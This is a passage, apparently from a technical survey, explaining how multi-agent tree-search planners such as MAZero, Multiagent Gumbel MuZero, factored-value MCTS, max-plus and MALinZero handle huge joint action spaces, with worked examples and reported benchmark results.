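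MAZero trains its model on five-step stretches of play, as MuZero does, but adds a loss term that compares each predicted hidden state with the encoding of what the agents actually observed next. The idea comes from EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from less data.

### Optimistic Search Lambda

MAZero also changes how the search values an action. Standard MCTS averages every result found below the action, so a few bad continuations can lower its value even if it also leads to a good one. With ten random joint actions at each node, most continuations may be bad. Liu and colleagues replace the average with *Optimistic Search Lambda*, or OS(λ), which keeps only the best estimates at each depth and gives deeper ones less weight.

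Each node below a state s provides one estimate of the value of s: the predicted rewards on the way to that node plus the value network's output there, all discounted for delay. At each depth d, OS(λ) keeps the top share 1 − ρ of these estimates and gives each a weight of λ^d. The value of s is the weighted mean:

V(s) = Σ λ^d · x / Σ λ^d

Both sums run over all the estimates x that OS(λ) has kept. MAZero sets λ to 0.8 and ρ to 0.75, so it keeps the best quarter of the estimates. Suppose the search has added nine nodes after action A, and OS(λ) keeps at least one estimate at each depth.

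| Depth | Estimates | Kept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The plain average of the nine estimates after action A is 0.48, while OS(λ) gives (0.5 + 0.72 + 0.64) / 2.44 = 0.76. If every estimate after action B is 0.6, both methods value B at 0.6, so A ranks below B under the plain average but above it under OS(λ).

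The search then turns this value into an advantage, which takes the place of Q in the PUCT formula:

A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · V(s′) − v(s)

Here s′ is the state after action a, r is the predicted reward and v(s) is the value network's estimate for s. If v(s) is 0.55 and there is no reward or discounting, A's advantage is 0.21 and B's is 0.05.

Liu and colleagues justify the optimism by noting that MAZero's model is deterministic. In a game of chance, a branch may look good because of a lucky outcome, and averaging over repeated tries shows its true value. In a deterministic model, the same joint action from the same state always leads to the same result. The team can choose the path to the 1.0 again, so poor results on neighbouring paths are no reason to value it less.

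However, the high estimate may come from an error in the model or the value network. Suppose all the true values at one depth are 0.5 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of four estimates then averages about 0.60, and the best four of sixteen average about 0.62. Guei and colleagues found that errors largely cancelled in MuZero's averages in Go, but discarding the lowest three quarters of the estimates removes the low errors that would have cancelled the high ones. Randomness in the environment adds a similar problem, because a deterministic model may predict success for a path that works only some of the time.

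The factor λ reduces the effect of errors, which tend to grow with depth. At λ = 0.8, an estimate five steps down has a third of the weight of one at the top. Real play also corrects errors, because if the search overrates a path, the team follows it and the value network learns from the worse-than-expected result. Liu and colleagues tried four settings each of ρ and λ on the map 8m, where two teams of eight marines fight. They found that optimism reliably sped up learning and that the depth weighting helped against model errors.

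### The advantage-weighted policy loss

Small samples also weaken the training target. In Sampled MuZero, the policy network learns to match the visit shares, which measure the sampled actions only relative to one another. If all ten sampled joint actions are poor, the least bad one still receives most of the visits, and the network learns to choose it more often.

*Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization* (AWPO) scales each term of the loss by how good the action is:

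l = − Σ ω(a) · exp( A(a) / α ) · log π(a)

In this formula, ω(a) is the action's share of the visits, A(a) is its optimistic advantage and π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it. A larger constant α reduces the effect of the advantages. With α at 3, the value in MAZero, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a factor of 1.40 and an action with an advantage of −1 gets 0.72. With α at 1, the factors would be 2.72 and 0.37.

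Liu and colleagues derive the AWPO loss from the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected advantage while keeping its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the search policy below a set limit. The solution is proportional to the search policy times exp(A/α), and for any one state the loss is smallest when the network matches this solution.

One experiment compared AWPO with plain imitation on a bandit with 100 actions worth 0 to 99 points. The learner drew two actions from its policy each round, and the better one became the training target. To remove chance from the comparison, the experiment averaged the loss over all possible pairs. Under a uniform starting policy, the 99-point action is the target with a probability of 1.99%, and the 20-point action with 0.41%. Plain imitation therefore gives the 99-point action about five times as much weight. With the advantages scaled to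 a standard deviation of 1 and α set to 1, AWPO raises that ratio to about 75. AWPO reached high values in far fewer of the 600 training steps than plain imitation did.

The learner in the bandit knew every action's true value, so the bandit shows the effect of the loss under ideal conditions. MAZero gets its advantages from OS(λ), so the exponential also applies to any overestimate. The larger α keeps this effect moderate.

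### Results on the StarCraft maps

Liu and colleagues compared MAZero with six other methods on 8 of SMAC's 23 maps, four easy ones chosen at random and four hard ones, with ten training runs per method. Of the six, only MAMBA has a learned model. The others are QMIX, QPLEX, RODE, CDS and MAPPO. MAZero had the best results on all eight maps for the same amount of play. On the easy maps, MAZero and MAMBA learned much faster than the other five methods, and MAZero's win rate varied less during training.

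The table gives MAZero's final win rates, with search during play and with each agent following its own policy network.

| Map | Steps of training | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 50,000 | 99% | 94% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 50,000 | 100% | 100% |
| so_many_baneling | 50,000 | 96% | 94% |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 95% | 62% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 400,000 | 89% | 77% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 1 million | 88% | 82% |
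| 8m_vs_9m | 1 million | 91% | 86% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 1 million | 92% | 86% |

Without search, the agents kept about 90% of their performance on average, though they did not communicate and each saw only its own observations. Training had therefore transferred most of the benefit of planning to the policy network. The exception was 2s_vs_1sc, where the win rate fell by a third.

Liu and colleagues attribute MAZero's large lead on 2c_vs_64zg to the many actions available to each agent. The small team probably helped too. If each agent independently has a 0.5 probability of sampling its right action, the chance that ten samples all miss the right joint action is 6% for the two agents on this map, but 99% for the ten marines on 10m_vs_11m.

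The eight maps tested do not include 27m_vs_30m, which has 10⁴² joint actions, and the largest team has ten agents. There is therefore little evidence that sampling works on harder problems.

Ablations, which remove parts of the system, suggest that both the search and the model contribute to performance. Removing OS(λ), AWPO or both slowed learning and lowered the final win rate on 8m and 2c_vs_64zg. In tests on four maps, removing communication or weight sharing also substantially reduced performance, and the version that treats the team as one agent learned to win only on 2m_vs_1z. Each ablation used three training runs, so the large effects are more reliable than the small ones.

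Liu and colleagues also compared 5 samples and 50 simulations with 10 samples and 100 simulations on 8m and 5m_vs_6m. The larger setting did better, but both numbers changed together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more samples and how much from more simulations.

The search and loss changes also helped single agents. Liu and colleagues divided the controls of two simulated machines into discrete steps. On a lunar lander with 400 actions, MAZero scored 185 after 250,000 steps of training, against 104 without OS(λ) and AWPO. After a million steps the two were nearly equal, at 277 and 274. On a two-legged walker with over 100,000 actions, MAZero still led after a million steps, with 5,189 against 4,266. Using the value information helped more in the larger action space, as the argument for AWPO predicts.

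MAZero's advantage looks smaller in later tests. Tang and colleagues reran it on MatGame with eight agents, ten actions each and payoffs that do not add up across agents. After 1,000 steps it scored 615, against 561 for MAPPO and 559 for QMIX. After 2,000 steps the scores were 672, 657 and 648, and MAZero's three runs had a spread of about 16 points. MAZero learned faster, but the others nearly caught up. MAMBA, its main rival on SMAC, dates from 2022, and the newer model in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) beat MAMBA across 12 SMAC maps with a very small training budget.

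### Sampling without repeats

Sampled MuZero wastes draws on repeats when the policy is concentrated. Suppose eight agents each give one action a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly among nine others. In a sample of ten draws, about four are then the same joint action, and the sample contains only 6.6 different joint actions on average. *Multiagent Gumbel MuZero* (Hao, Hao et al., 2024) instead draws k different joint actions.

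Single-agent Gumbel MuZero also samples actions without repeats, but it has to score every action. A team cannot score 10⁸ joint actions, so Hao and colleagues use stochastic beam search to build the sample one agent at a time.

1. Give each of the first agent's actions a score, its log-probability plus Gumbel noise, and keep the k highest.
2. Extend every kept partial joint action by each action of the next agent, and draw a noisy score for each extension.
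3. Shift the scores of each group of extensions so that the best one has exactly the score of the partial joint action it extends.
4. Keep the k highest scores overall, and repeat from step 2 until every agent has an action.

The shift in step 3 replaces a raw score g with

− ln( e^(−G) − e^(−Z) + e^(−g) )

where G is the score of the partial joint action and Z is the highest raw score among its extensions. If G is 1.0 and the raw scores are 1.5 and 0.3, the new scores are 1.0 and 0.12. A partial joint action's score is therefore the highest score that any of its completions can reach, so dropping it never loses a completion that belongs in the top k. For eight agents with ten actions each and k = 16, the method computes at most 8 × 16 × 10 = 1,280 scores. It also works for policies in which later agents respond to earlier agents' choices, although Hao and colleagues used independent policies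 in their experiments.

The search draws a sample of this kind at every node, whereas single-agent Gumbel MuZero samples only at the root. Like the single-agent method, it uses Sequential Halving at the root and takes its training target from values rather than visit counts:

π′(a) = π(a) · exp( σ(A(a)) ) / z

Here σ is an increasing function that scales the advantages, and z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To compute z, Hao and colleagues assume that every joint action without a visit has an advantage of 0. Then

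z = 1 + Σ π(a) · ( exp( σ(A(a)) ) − 1 )

and the sum covers only the k sampled joint actions. If one sampled joint action has a prior of 0.001 and σ(A) of 5, and the others have no advantage, z is 1.15 and the target for that joint action is 0.13. MAZero's loss also multiplies by an exponential of the advantage, but it starts from the visit shares, which are coarse when there are few simulations.

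Likely joint actions enter the sample more often than unlikely ones, so the loss divides each term by the joint action's probability of being in the sample. That probability is 1 − exp( −π(a) · e^(−κ) ), where π(a) is the joint action's prior and κ is the highest score among the joint actions left out of the sample. With κ at −3, a joint action with a prior of 0.5 is almost certain to be in the sample and gets a weight of about 1. A joint action with a prior of 0.01 is in the sample 18% of the time and gets a weight of 5.5 when it appears.

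Hao and colleagues tested the sampling method on its own in two payoff games, with four samples per round and ten runs per method. In one game, two agents choose among three actions. They get 8 points if both choose A, 6 if both choose B or both choose C, and 0 or −12 otherwise. Both B and both C are coordination traps because an agent that switches alone lowers the score. Drawing without replacement found the best joint action much more often than drawing with replacement or MAPPO did. If each agent chooses B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.05, four draws with replacement include "both A" 1% of the time, while four different draws include it about 5% of the time.

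In the second test, Switch4, four agents must swap sides through a corridor one agent wide. They have 625 joint actions per step, and the best solution takes 17 steps. Hao and colleagues compared their method with a team version of Sampled AlphaZero, which samples joint actions with replacement, and gave both a perfect simulator. With budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 simulations and five runs each, their method found significantly better solutions at every budget and did well even with two simulations. The methods differ in both sampling and training target, so the test does not show how much each difference contributed.

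Drawing without replacement helps least when the policy is spread out. At p = 0.5 with eight agents and ten actions each, two draws are almost never the same, so avoiding repeats barely changes the 97% chance of a miss.

Other recent methods keep the sampling and refine the proposal. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses a Gumbel search as the inner step of a planner for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The paper notes that the search improves on the proposal only under suitable assumptions, such as reliable value estimates. *MALinZero* (2025) and NonZero choose joint actions by estimating their payoffs from per-agent parts.

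## Splitting the joint choice by agent or by group

Sampling treats each joint action as one choice. A search can also split that choice, either by letting the agents choose one after another inside the tree or by keeping value estimates for small groups of agents whose actions affect each other.

### One agent after another

With three warehouse robots and five actions each, an ordinary tree has 125 branches at every state, while a sequential tree has five, one for each action of robot 1. Each branch leads to an intermediate node where robot 2 chooses, and each of robot 2's branches leads to a node where robot 3 chooses. The simulator carries out the joint action only after robot 3 chooses, then returns the next state and the reward.

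| | One branch per joint action | One agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Branches at each node | 125 | 5 |
| Levels per time step | 1 | 3 |
| Complete joint actions | 125 | 125 |
| Nodes needed to hold them all | 125 | 155 |

Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that choosing jointly and choosing one agent at a time are equivalent problems, because every choice available in one is available in the other with the same objective value. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits the choice further, into yes-or-no decisions. A robot with five actions then picks from eight labels, three of them duplicates, in three steps. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which adapts that work, the exact equivalence requires a longer planning horizon. Three such robots would need nine tree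 levels per time step.

The sequential tree still contains all 125 joint actions, but one source of its gain is that joint actions share statistics. A simulation that tries "north, east, wait" updates the averages for robot 1 going north, for robots 1 and 2 going north and east, and for the full joint action. If 100 simulations spread evenly, each of robot 1's actions gets 20 tries and each pair of actions for robots 1 and 2 gets four, while a joint action gets at most one or two. Suppose north takes robot 1 into a dead end whatever the others do. A few tries are enough to lower north's average, and the search then neglects all 25 joint actions that begin with it. A search with one branch per joint action has to discover the dead end separately for each of those 25.

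The other source is a prior that depends on the earlier choices:

P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = p₁(a₁) · p₂(a₂ | a₁) · p₃(a₃ | a₁, a₂)

For the two robots that must carry a shelf past a pillar on the same side, p₁ can give left and right 50% each, and p₂ can always choose the same side as robot 1. Left-left and right-right then each have a prior of ½, which independent policies cannot produce.

Priors are also larger in a sequential tree. In the earlier example with eight agents, a joint action in which one agent left its favourite had a prior of 0.0012, and the search first tried it after about 4,100 simulations. In a sequential tree, the same departure has a prior of 0.044 among that agent's ten branches. With the same lead of 0.1 for the favourite and the same exploration constant of 1.25, the search first tries it after 22 visits to the node where that agent chooses.

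### What the split costs

Shared averages can mislead the search, because an agent's early statistics include bad replies from the agents after it. In the climbing game, suppose that agent 1 chooses first, and that agent 2 tries each reply once and then repeats the best one. After n visits to each of agent 1's actions, their averages are

A: 11 − 52/n  B: 7 − 38/n  C: 5 − 10/n

The safe action C leads at first. A overtakes it only at the eighth visit to each action, after 24 simulations, while a joint-action tree can try every cell in nine simulations. With a small exploration constant, the search could abandon A before it overtakes C.

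The order of the agents also matters. If agent 2 chooses first in the same game, A needs ten visits to take the lead, so the search needs 30 simulations. With a small budget, the first agents' choices get the most simulations and the last agents' choices get the most context, so it seems sensible to put the agents whose actions matter most to the others first. The order makes no difference with an unlimited budget, since the tree contains the same joint actions either way.

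A sequential tree is also deep, because each time step adds one level per agent. With 100 simulations, a search that adds one node per simulation can reach at most 33 time steps ahead for three agents and three for 27 agents, even if it never branches. If the network evaluates every new node, as in AlphaZero, one time step for n agents takes n network calls instead of one. The network must also evaluate partial joint actions, such as "robot 1 goes north and the others have not chosen yet". Bertsekas counts n − 1 additional value functions for these intermediate states and suggests approximating them with neural networks. Running a large network once per real state and a small one for each agent's choice would take less computation.

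Bertsekas uses the sequential form for *rollout*, which improves an existing base policy by looking one step ahead. Robot 1 compares its five actions, assuming the others follow the base policy. Robot 2 then compares its five, given robot 1's new action, and robot 3 does the same. This takes 15 evaluations instead of 125, and Bertsekas proves that the resulting policy is never worse than the base policy. All agents must know the state, agree on an order and learn the choices of those before them.

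The method cannot leave a coordination trap, however. From (B, B) in the climbing game, agent 1 evaluates A while agent 2 still plays B, gets −30 and keeps playing B. A sequential tree search can escape because it also searches agent 2's replies to A. Bertsekas argues that a simple base policy is unlikely to be a trap, but this is less reassuring when the improvement step repeats, because he also proves that repetition moves the method toward a policy that no single agent can improve. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) gives a weaker improvement guarantee for the one-agent-at-a-time version than for the joint version, but reports comparable performance in its experiments.

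Pitanov, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of tree directly in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. Their agents had to reach separate goals on a 16×16 grid, usually through one central passage. Each search used 1,000 simulations with random playouts and no neural network. The table gives the share of agents that reached their goals within 64 steps, averaged over 100 maps.

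| Agents | Joint actions | Joint-action tree | Sequential tree | Sequential tree with subgoals | Separate shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 31% | 43% | 100% | 84% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 29% | 48% | 99% | 66% |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 24% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

Splitting the choice helped at every size, but changing the reward helped much more. The subgoal version gives each agent a small reward for reaching a cell two steps ahead on its own shortest path. Without this reward, random playouts seldom reach a goal, so the search has little basis for comparing moves. A trained value network might solve the same problem. For 16 agents, a decision took 12.1 seconds with the joint-action tree and 12.7 with the sequential one. The subgoal version took 4.2 seconds because Pitanov and colleagues cut its playouts to ten steps. Planning separate shortest paths took 0.02 seconds.

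### Value estimates for groups

A sequential tree still puts every agent's choice on one path, even when two robots at opposite ends of the warehouse have nothing to do with each other. A *coordination graph* drops such connections. It has one node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose payoffs depend on each other. The value of a joint action is then a sum over the edges:

Q(a) ≈ Σ Q_ij(a_i, a_j)

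For three robots in a chain, where robot 2 interacts with both neighbours, the sum needs two tables of 25 values, or 50 values instead of 125. A chain of ten robots needs 225 values instead of 9.8 million. Groups can also have more than two members.

Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, built such graphs into Monte Carlo tree search for teams that pool their partial observations. The method is known as *factored-value MCTS*. At each node of the tree, every group e keeps its own average return Q_e and number of tries n_e for each combination of its members' actions. The search then follows the joint action with the highest total score:

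Σ [ Q_e(a_e) + c · √( ln(N + 1) / n_e(a_e) ) ]

Here a_e is the actions of the group's members and N is the number of visits to the node. Each Q_e averages the whole team's return, so it estimates the total rather than the group's share.

Suppose each of the three robots in the chain can go or wait, the node has had 20 visits, and c is 0.5. With only two actions per robot, the two tables together hold as many values as there are joint actions (eight), but the steps are the same at any size.

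| Pair | Actions | Tries | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | go, go | 2 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 2 | wait, go | 8 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 1 and 2 | go, wait | 7 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 2 | wait, wait | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | go, go | 5 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 3 | go, wait | 5 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 2 and 3 | wait, go | 9 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 2 and 3 | wait, wait | 1 | 0.35 | 1.22 |

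*Variable elimination* finds the highest total without listing every joint action. It removes one agent at a time and records that agent's best action for each combination of its neighbours' actions.

1. Remove robot 1. If robot 2 goes, robot 1's best reply is to wait, with a score of 0.91. If robot 2 waits, its best reply is to go, with 0.83.
2. Remove robot 3. Its best reply is to wait in both cases, with 1.09 if robot 2 goes and 1.22 if robot 2 waits.
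3. Choose for robot 2. Going totals 0.91 + 1.09 = 2.00, and waiting totals 0.83 + 1.22 = 2.05, so robot 2 waits.
4. Read off the replies. Robot 1 goes and robot 3 waits.

The bonus for "wait, wait", which had been tried only once, decided this choice. Suppose the simulation returns 0.4. The average for "go, wait" in the first pair moves from 0.50 to 0.49, and the average for "wait, wait" in the second pair moves from 0.35 to 0.38. When the budget runs out, the search repeats the four steps without the bonuses. With the averages in the table, robot 2 would then go and the other two would wait, with a total of 1.30 against 0.95.

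Because each group averages the whole team's return, its estimates also depend on what the other agents did. Amato and Oliehoek prove that the method still finds the best joint action if the true value is a sum over groups, the groups do not overlap, and each group's actions are sampled independently of the others'. Overlapping groups, such as two pairs that share robot 2, add a bias, which remains small if the shared agent's choice makes little difference to the other group's payoff. Amato and Oliehoek could not show that the exploration rule samples the groups' actions independently, so their guarantee does not cover the search itself.

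In Amato and Oliehoek's firefighting tests, agents in a line chose which houses to protect, and each pair of neighbours formed a group. With four agents and 81 joint actions, ordinary search did poorly with few simulations but overtook the factored versions with many. With ten agents and 59,049 joint actions, ordinary search was only slightly better than acting at random, while the factored versions did much better. They also tried giving each group its own tree, which stored only that group's history. This version did well with very few simulations but stopped improving as more were added. On a task in which sensors track a moving target, it settled on poor solutions because a group's own history no longer showed where the target had been.

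### Max-plus messages

The order of elimination matters. Removing robot 2 first would leave a new table that links robots 1 and 3, who were not neighbours before. On graphs with many edges such tables grow exponentially, and the search cannot stop the calculation halfway. Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, replaced variable elimination with *max-plus*, in which neighbours exchange messages. The message from agent i to agent j has one number for each action of j:

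μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ Q_i(a_i) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ μ_ki(a_i) ]

The sum runs over i's other neighbours k, and Q_i is an optional estimate for agent i alone. After the last round, each agent takes the action with the highest sum of Q_i and incoming messages. In the chain of three robots, with the scores from the table and no Q_i, robot 1's message to robot 2 is 0.91 for going and 0.83 for waiting, as in step 1.

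Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges, and the search can stop after any round. On a graph without cycles, the messages converge to the exact answer. On a graph with cycles, they may never converge, although the method often works in practice. Exploration bonuses make this problem worse because a bonus added in every round accumulates as messages pass around the cycle. Choudhury and colleagues therefore add a pair's bonus only once, after the final round. In a test with four agents, the pair bonus made little difference when the search already used the estimates Q_i and a bonus on each agent's own actions.

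Choudhury and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated computer network in which each agent decides whether to reboot its machine. Both versions of factored search performed about equally well, but with 32 machines in a ring, max-plus took about 16 seconds per decision and variable elimination about 35. Ordinary MCTS used up the computer's 128 GB of memory with more than eight machines.

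Their second task had up to 48 delivery drones with ten actions each, or 10⁴⁸ joint actions. Drones shared an edge if they were close together or had the same destination, so the graph changed as they moved. Max-plus can handle this many joint actions because it stores statistics only for single agents and pairs. With eight drones it took about 1 second per decision, compared with 40 seconds for variable elimination, and it still solved the task with 48 drones. These searches ran 4,000 to 24,000 simulations per decision and used no policy prior or value network. They looked ten steps ahead and ignored everything after that. Choudhury and colleagues leave combining the method with AlphaZero to future work.

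### Dividing the credit

The whole team's return is a noisy measure of what one pair did. Suppose each of 30 robots adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the return. The standard deviation is then 5.5 for the total and 1.4 for one pair's contribution. Estimating the value of the pair's actions to the same precision therefore takes 15 times as many simulations when using the total instead of the pair's own contribution.

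In *Structural Credit Assignment-Guided Coordinated MCTS* (2023), Che, Wang and colleagues argue that factored-value MCTS makes coordination hard to find by rewarding each agent with the global payoff while all the other agents are exploring too. This objection fits Amato and Oliehoek's method best. In Choudhury and colleagues' algorithm, a pair's estimate uses only the rewards of its own two members, if the simulator reports rewards per agent.

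Che and colleagues divide the payoff by *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory. An agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all possible joining orders. In one of their examples, agent 2 forms a pair with each of agents 1, 3 and 4, and the pairs earn 20, 12 and 15. If a pair earns nothing until both members have joined, each member adds the pair's payoff in half of the orders, so the two split it equally. The shares are 10 for agent 1, 23.5 for agent 2, 6 for agent 3 and 7.5 for agent 4, which add up to the team's payoff of 47.

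Computing an agent's Shapley value normally requires checking every subset of the other agents. On a coordination graph, only subsets of the agent's neighbours matter. For an agent with three neighbours in a team of 30, this reduces the number of subsets from 537 million to eight. The search passes each agent's share back up the tree and combines the shares into estimates for the groups. It then chooses joint actions using max-sum, a close relative of max-plus, with a bonus on each agent's own actions.

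They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Warehouse patrols.** Between 5 and 30 robots patrolled a 16×16 grid, and the method left regions unvisited for the shortest average time. With five robots, ordinary MCTS beat factored-value MCTS, but with ten it exceeded the ten-minute limit.
- **Traffic signals.** On two synthetic and two real road networks, the method gave shorter average travel times than factored-value MCTS, a standard control rule and a reinforcement-learning method. On the network from Hangzhou, looking two steps ahead instead of one cut travel time by another 3%, and a third step added almost nothing.
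- **Police patrols.** With 30 officers on a network of 284 intersections, the method reduced accident risk by a further 5% compared with factored-value MCTS. An exact optimiser did better still, but it could not handle 32 or more planning steps.

Each result is an average over 40 instances. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results because it assumes that the estimates for all groups but one are already nearly correct.

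### A learned policy on the graph

*Learning Cooperation and Online Planning Through Simulation and Graph Convolutional Network* (Mahmud, Faisal and colleagues, 2021) came closer to AlphaZero with a planner called SiCLOP. Its network takes each agent's immediate surroundings and the coordination graph as input. Neighbouring agents exchange information in every layer, so two layers carry it two edges away. The network outputs a policy for each agent and a value estimate, and, as in AlphaZero, it trains on the results of the search.

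SiCLOP also prunes the joint actions at every node. It first draws a joint action from the policies. Then, for each agent in turn, it feeds the other agents' current actions to the network and draws a new action from the resulting policy. Every full pass adds one joint action to a small set, and the tree branches only on that set. Later agents can react to earlier ones, as in a sequential tree, but the tree needs no extra levels. Mahmud and colleagues argue that repeated passes with a well-trained network lead to a joint policy that no agent can improve alone. That policy may be a coordination trap, and pruning can then discard the joint actions that would lead out of it.

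Mahmud and colleagues trained SiCLOP for 500 episodes with eight drones on a 15×15 grid with obstacles, then compared it with factored-value MCTS with max-plus and with ABC, in which agents plan separately using learned models of their teammates. SiCLOP avoided almost all collisions and scored clearly higher than both on three grid sizes. With 10 seconds per decision, the factored search often kept its drones still to avoid penalties. The factored search had no training, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a learned policy than for the value of the pruning, which the researchers did not test separately.

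Since the network takes only each agent's surroundings as input, it also runs on larger maps without retraining. With 150 drones on a 100×100 grid, it averaged 1.52 points per drone, compared with about 1 on the training grid. Drones also earn points for moving closer to their goals, so longer routes may explain the higher score.

### Wrong and dense graphs

Choudhury and colleagues note that an expert still has to define the graph in advance. If the graph lacks an important edge, the search cannot represent that interaction. In the climbing game, two agents joined by an edge share a table of all nine payoffs, and the search can find (A, A). Without the edge, each agent has only the average payoff for each of its own actions, and these averages favour C.

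Groups that are too small cause the same problem. Suppose three robots must lift a crate together, earning 1 if all three lift and −1 if only two do. If the third robot lifts in 10% of simulations, the pair estimate for "lift, lift" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so each pair learns to wait, and only a group of all three can represent the solution.

A rough graph can be better than none. Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* on teams whose members move around, so that no fixed graph is correct. They used an arbitrary graph, a line for odd numbers of agents and separate pairs for even numbers. With many agents, planning with this graph beat planning over whole joint actions, which could not run with more than five agents on a task of collecting rocks. With few agents, joint planning did better. Results also depended on how the planner searched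 for the best joint action. Variable elimination did best on the tasks with moving agents, but max-plus earned much higher returns in firefighting. Variable elimination finds the exact maximum, but the values it maximizes are rough estimates, so the action it picks is not necessarily a good one.

A dense graph takes little memory to store but is hard to maximise over. If ten agents with five actions each are all connected, the graph has 45 pairs and only 1,125 values. But the first step of variable elimination creates a table of 5⁹, or about 2 million, entries. Max-plus avoids that table but passes messages around many cycles.

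Even a sparse graph can have too many values to estimate with a small budget. On the StarCraft map 27m_vs_30m, two marines with about 36 actions each have 1,296 combinations, and 100 simulations can try at most 8% of them. Without a policy prior to rank the combinations, factored search needs thousands of simulations, as in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments.

Some newer methods don't need to be given a graph. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns its graph by mixing several fully connected ones. On a task called Gather, this method learned to coordinate, while QMIX did not within a million episodes. The method does not use tree search. Tang and colleagues designed NonZero, which does, to score changes by one or two agents at a time so that it can look for useful pairs during planning.

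## Estimating joint values from per-agent parts

A coordination graph can also have no edges. Each agent then has one number for each of its own actions, and the value of a joint action is a plain sum:

Q(a) ≈ θ₁(a₁) + θ₂(a₂) + … + θₙ(aₙ)

With n = 8 agents and d = 10 actions each, there are 10⁸ joint actions, but the sum has only n·d = 80 terms to estimate, one for each action of each agent. *MALinZero* (NeurIPS 2025) combines this sum with MAZero's learned model and search. At each node, it estimates the terms from the returns of the simulations that have passed through that node.

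### Predicting untried joint actions

Suppose two robots can each go left or right. The search has tried "left, left" with a return of 0.3, "right, left" with 0.7 and "left, right" with 0.5. Moving robot 1 to the right added 0.4 and moving robot 2 to the right added 0.2. Adding both gains to 0.3 predicts 0.9 for "right, right", which the search has never tried. If the payoff is exactly a sum of per-agent parts, with no noise, then 1 + n(d − 1) well-chosen joint actions are enough to predict all the others, where n is the number of agents and d is the number of actions each has. For eight agents with ten actions each, that is 73 joint actions.

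The prediction fails when the robots' actions depend on each other. If the two robots carrying a shelf past a pillar must pass on the same side, "left, left" returns 1 and the two mismatched joint actions return 0. The sum then predicts −1 for "right, right", which actually returns 1.

Reinforcement-learning methods without search have used the same idea for years. VDN adds up one value per agent. QMIX can combine the agents' values in any way, as long as the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises. Fu and colleagues proved that such decompositions cannot represent a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If agent 1's value for action 1 is at least as high as for action 2, the joint value of (1,1) must be at least that of (2,1), but the reward is 0 for (1,1) and 1 for (2,1). If agent 1's value is higher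 for action 2, the same problem arises with (2,2) and (1,2).

### The LinUCT rule

MALinZero writes each joint action as a vector a with n·d entries, which are 1 for the action each agent takes and 0 elsewhere. After t simulations, it chooses the numbers θ that minimise

Σ f( X_s − θ·a_s ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

where X_s is the return of simulation s, f is a loss function and the sum runs over the simulations so far. The last term, with λ = 0.0001, makes the solution unique and sets θ to 0 for individual actions that no simulation has tried. The search then scores each joint action by a rule called *LinUCT*:

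θ·a + β · √( aᵀ V⁻¹ a ), with V = λI + Σ w_s · a_s a_sᵀ

The weight w_s comes from the loss function and is 1 for ordinary least squares. V records how often the search has tried each individual action and each pair of actions together. The square root is larger when past simulations provide less information about a joint action. In the two-robot example, it is about 1 for the three joint actions already tried and 1.73 for "right, right", so that joint action has both the highest estimate and the largest bonus. If a joint action includes an individual action that no simulation has tried, the square root is at least 100.

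For n = 8 agents with d = 10 actions each, V has n²d² = 6,400 entries. MALinZero avoids recomputing V⁻¹ by storing V⁻¹a for each child and updating it after every simulation, which reduces the work per child from order n²d² to order nd.

Without the bonus, the best joint action is easy to find because each agent takes the action with its own highest term. The bonus depends on the whole combination of actions, and the paper describes finding the exact maximum as NP-hard. It proposes a greedy algorithm guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum. However, each greedy step picks the best element from the set of all joint actions, so the algorithm still has to search 10⁸ of them. A second version of the theorem works with one block of actions per agent, but the supporting proof covers only sets of whole joint actions.

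### New children during the search

MALinZero first samples 60% of a node's permitted children from the policy, as MAZero does. On later visits, it uses LinUCT to search the whole joint action space for better actions and adds them until the node is full. After that, it chooses only among the existing children. A node can have 3 children in MatGame and 7 in the StarCraft tasks, so LinUCT can add about one child per node in MatGame and three in StarCraft.

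With so few children, the sum is based on little data. In MatGame, a node starts with about two joint actions. If their returns are positive, the joint action with the highest estimate is always the better of those two, because every other combination includes terms from the worse one or terms that are still 0. The value estimate alone therefore cannot lead the search to a new child, and the choice depends on the exploration bonus. In StarCraft, four sampled children can share enough individual actions for the sum to favor a new combination, as the three joint actions did in the two-robot example.

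### The bonus for a single agent

The search itself does not use LinUCT's bonus with the constant β. It replaces the bonus with

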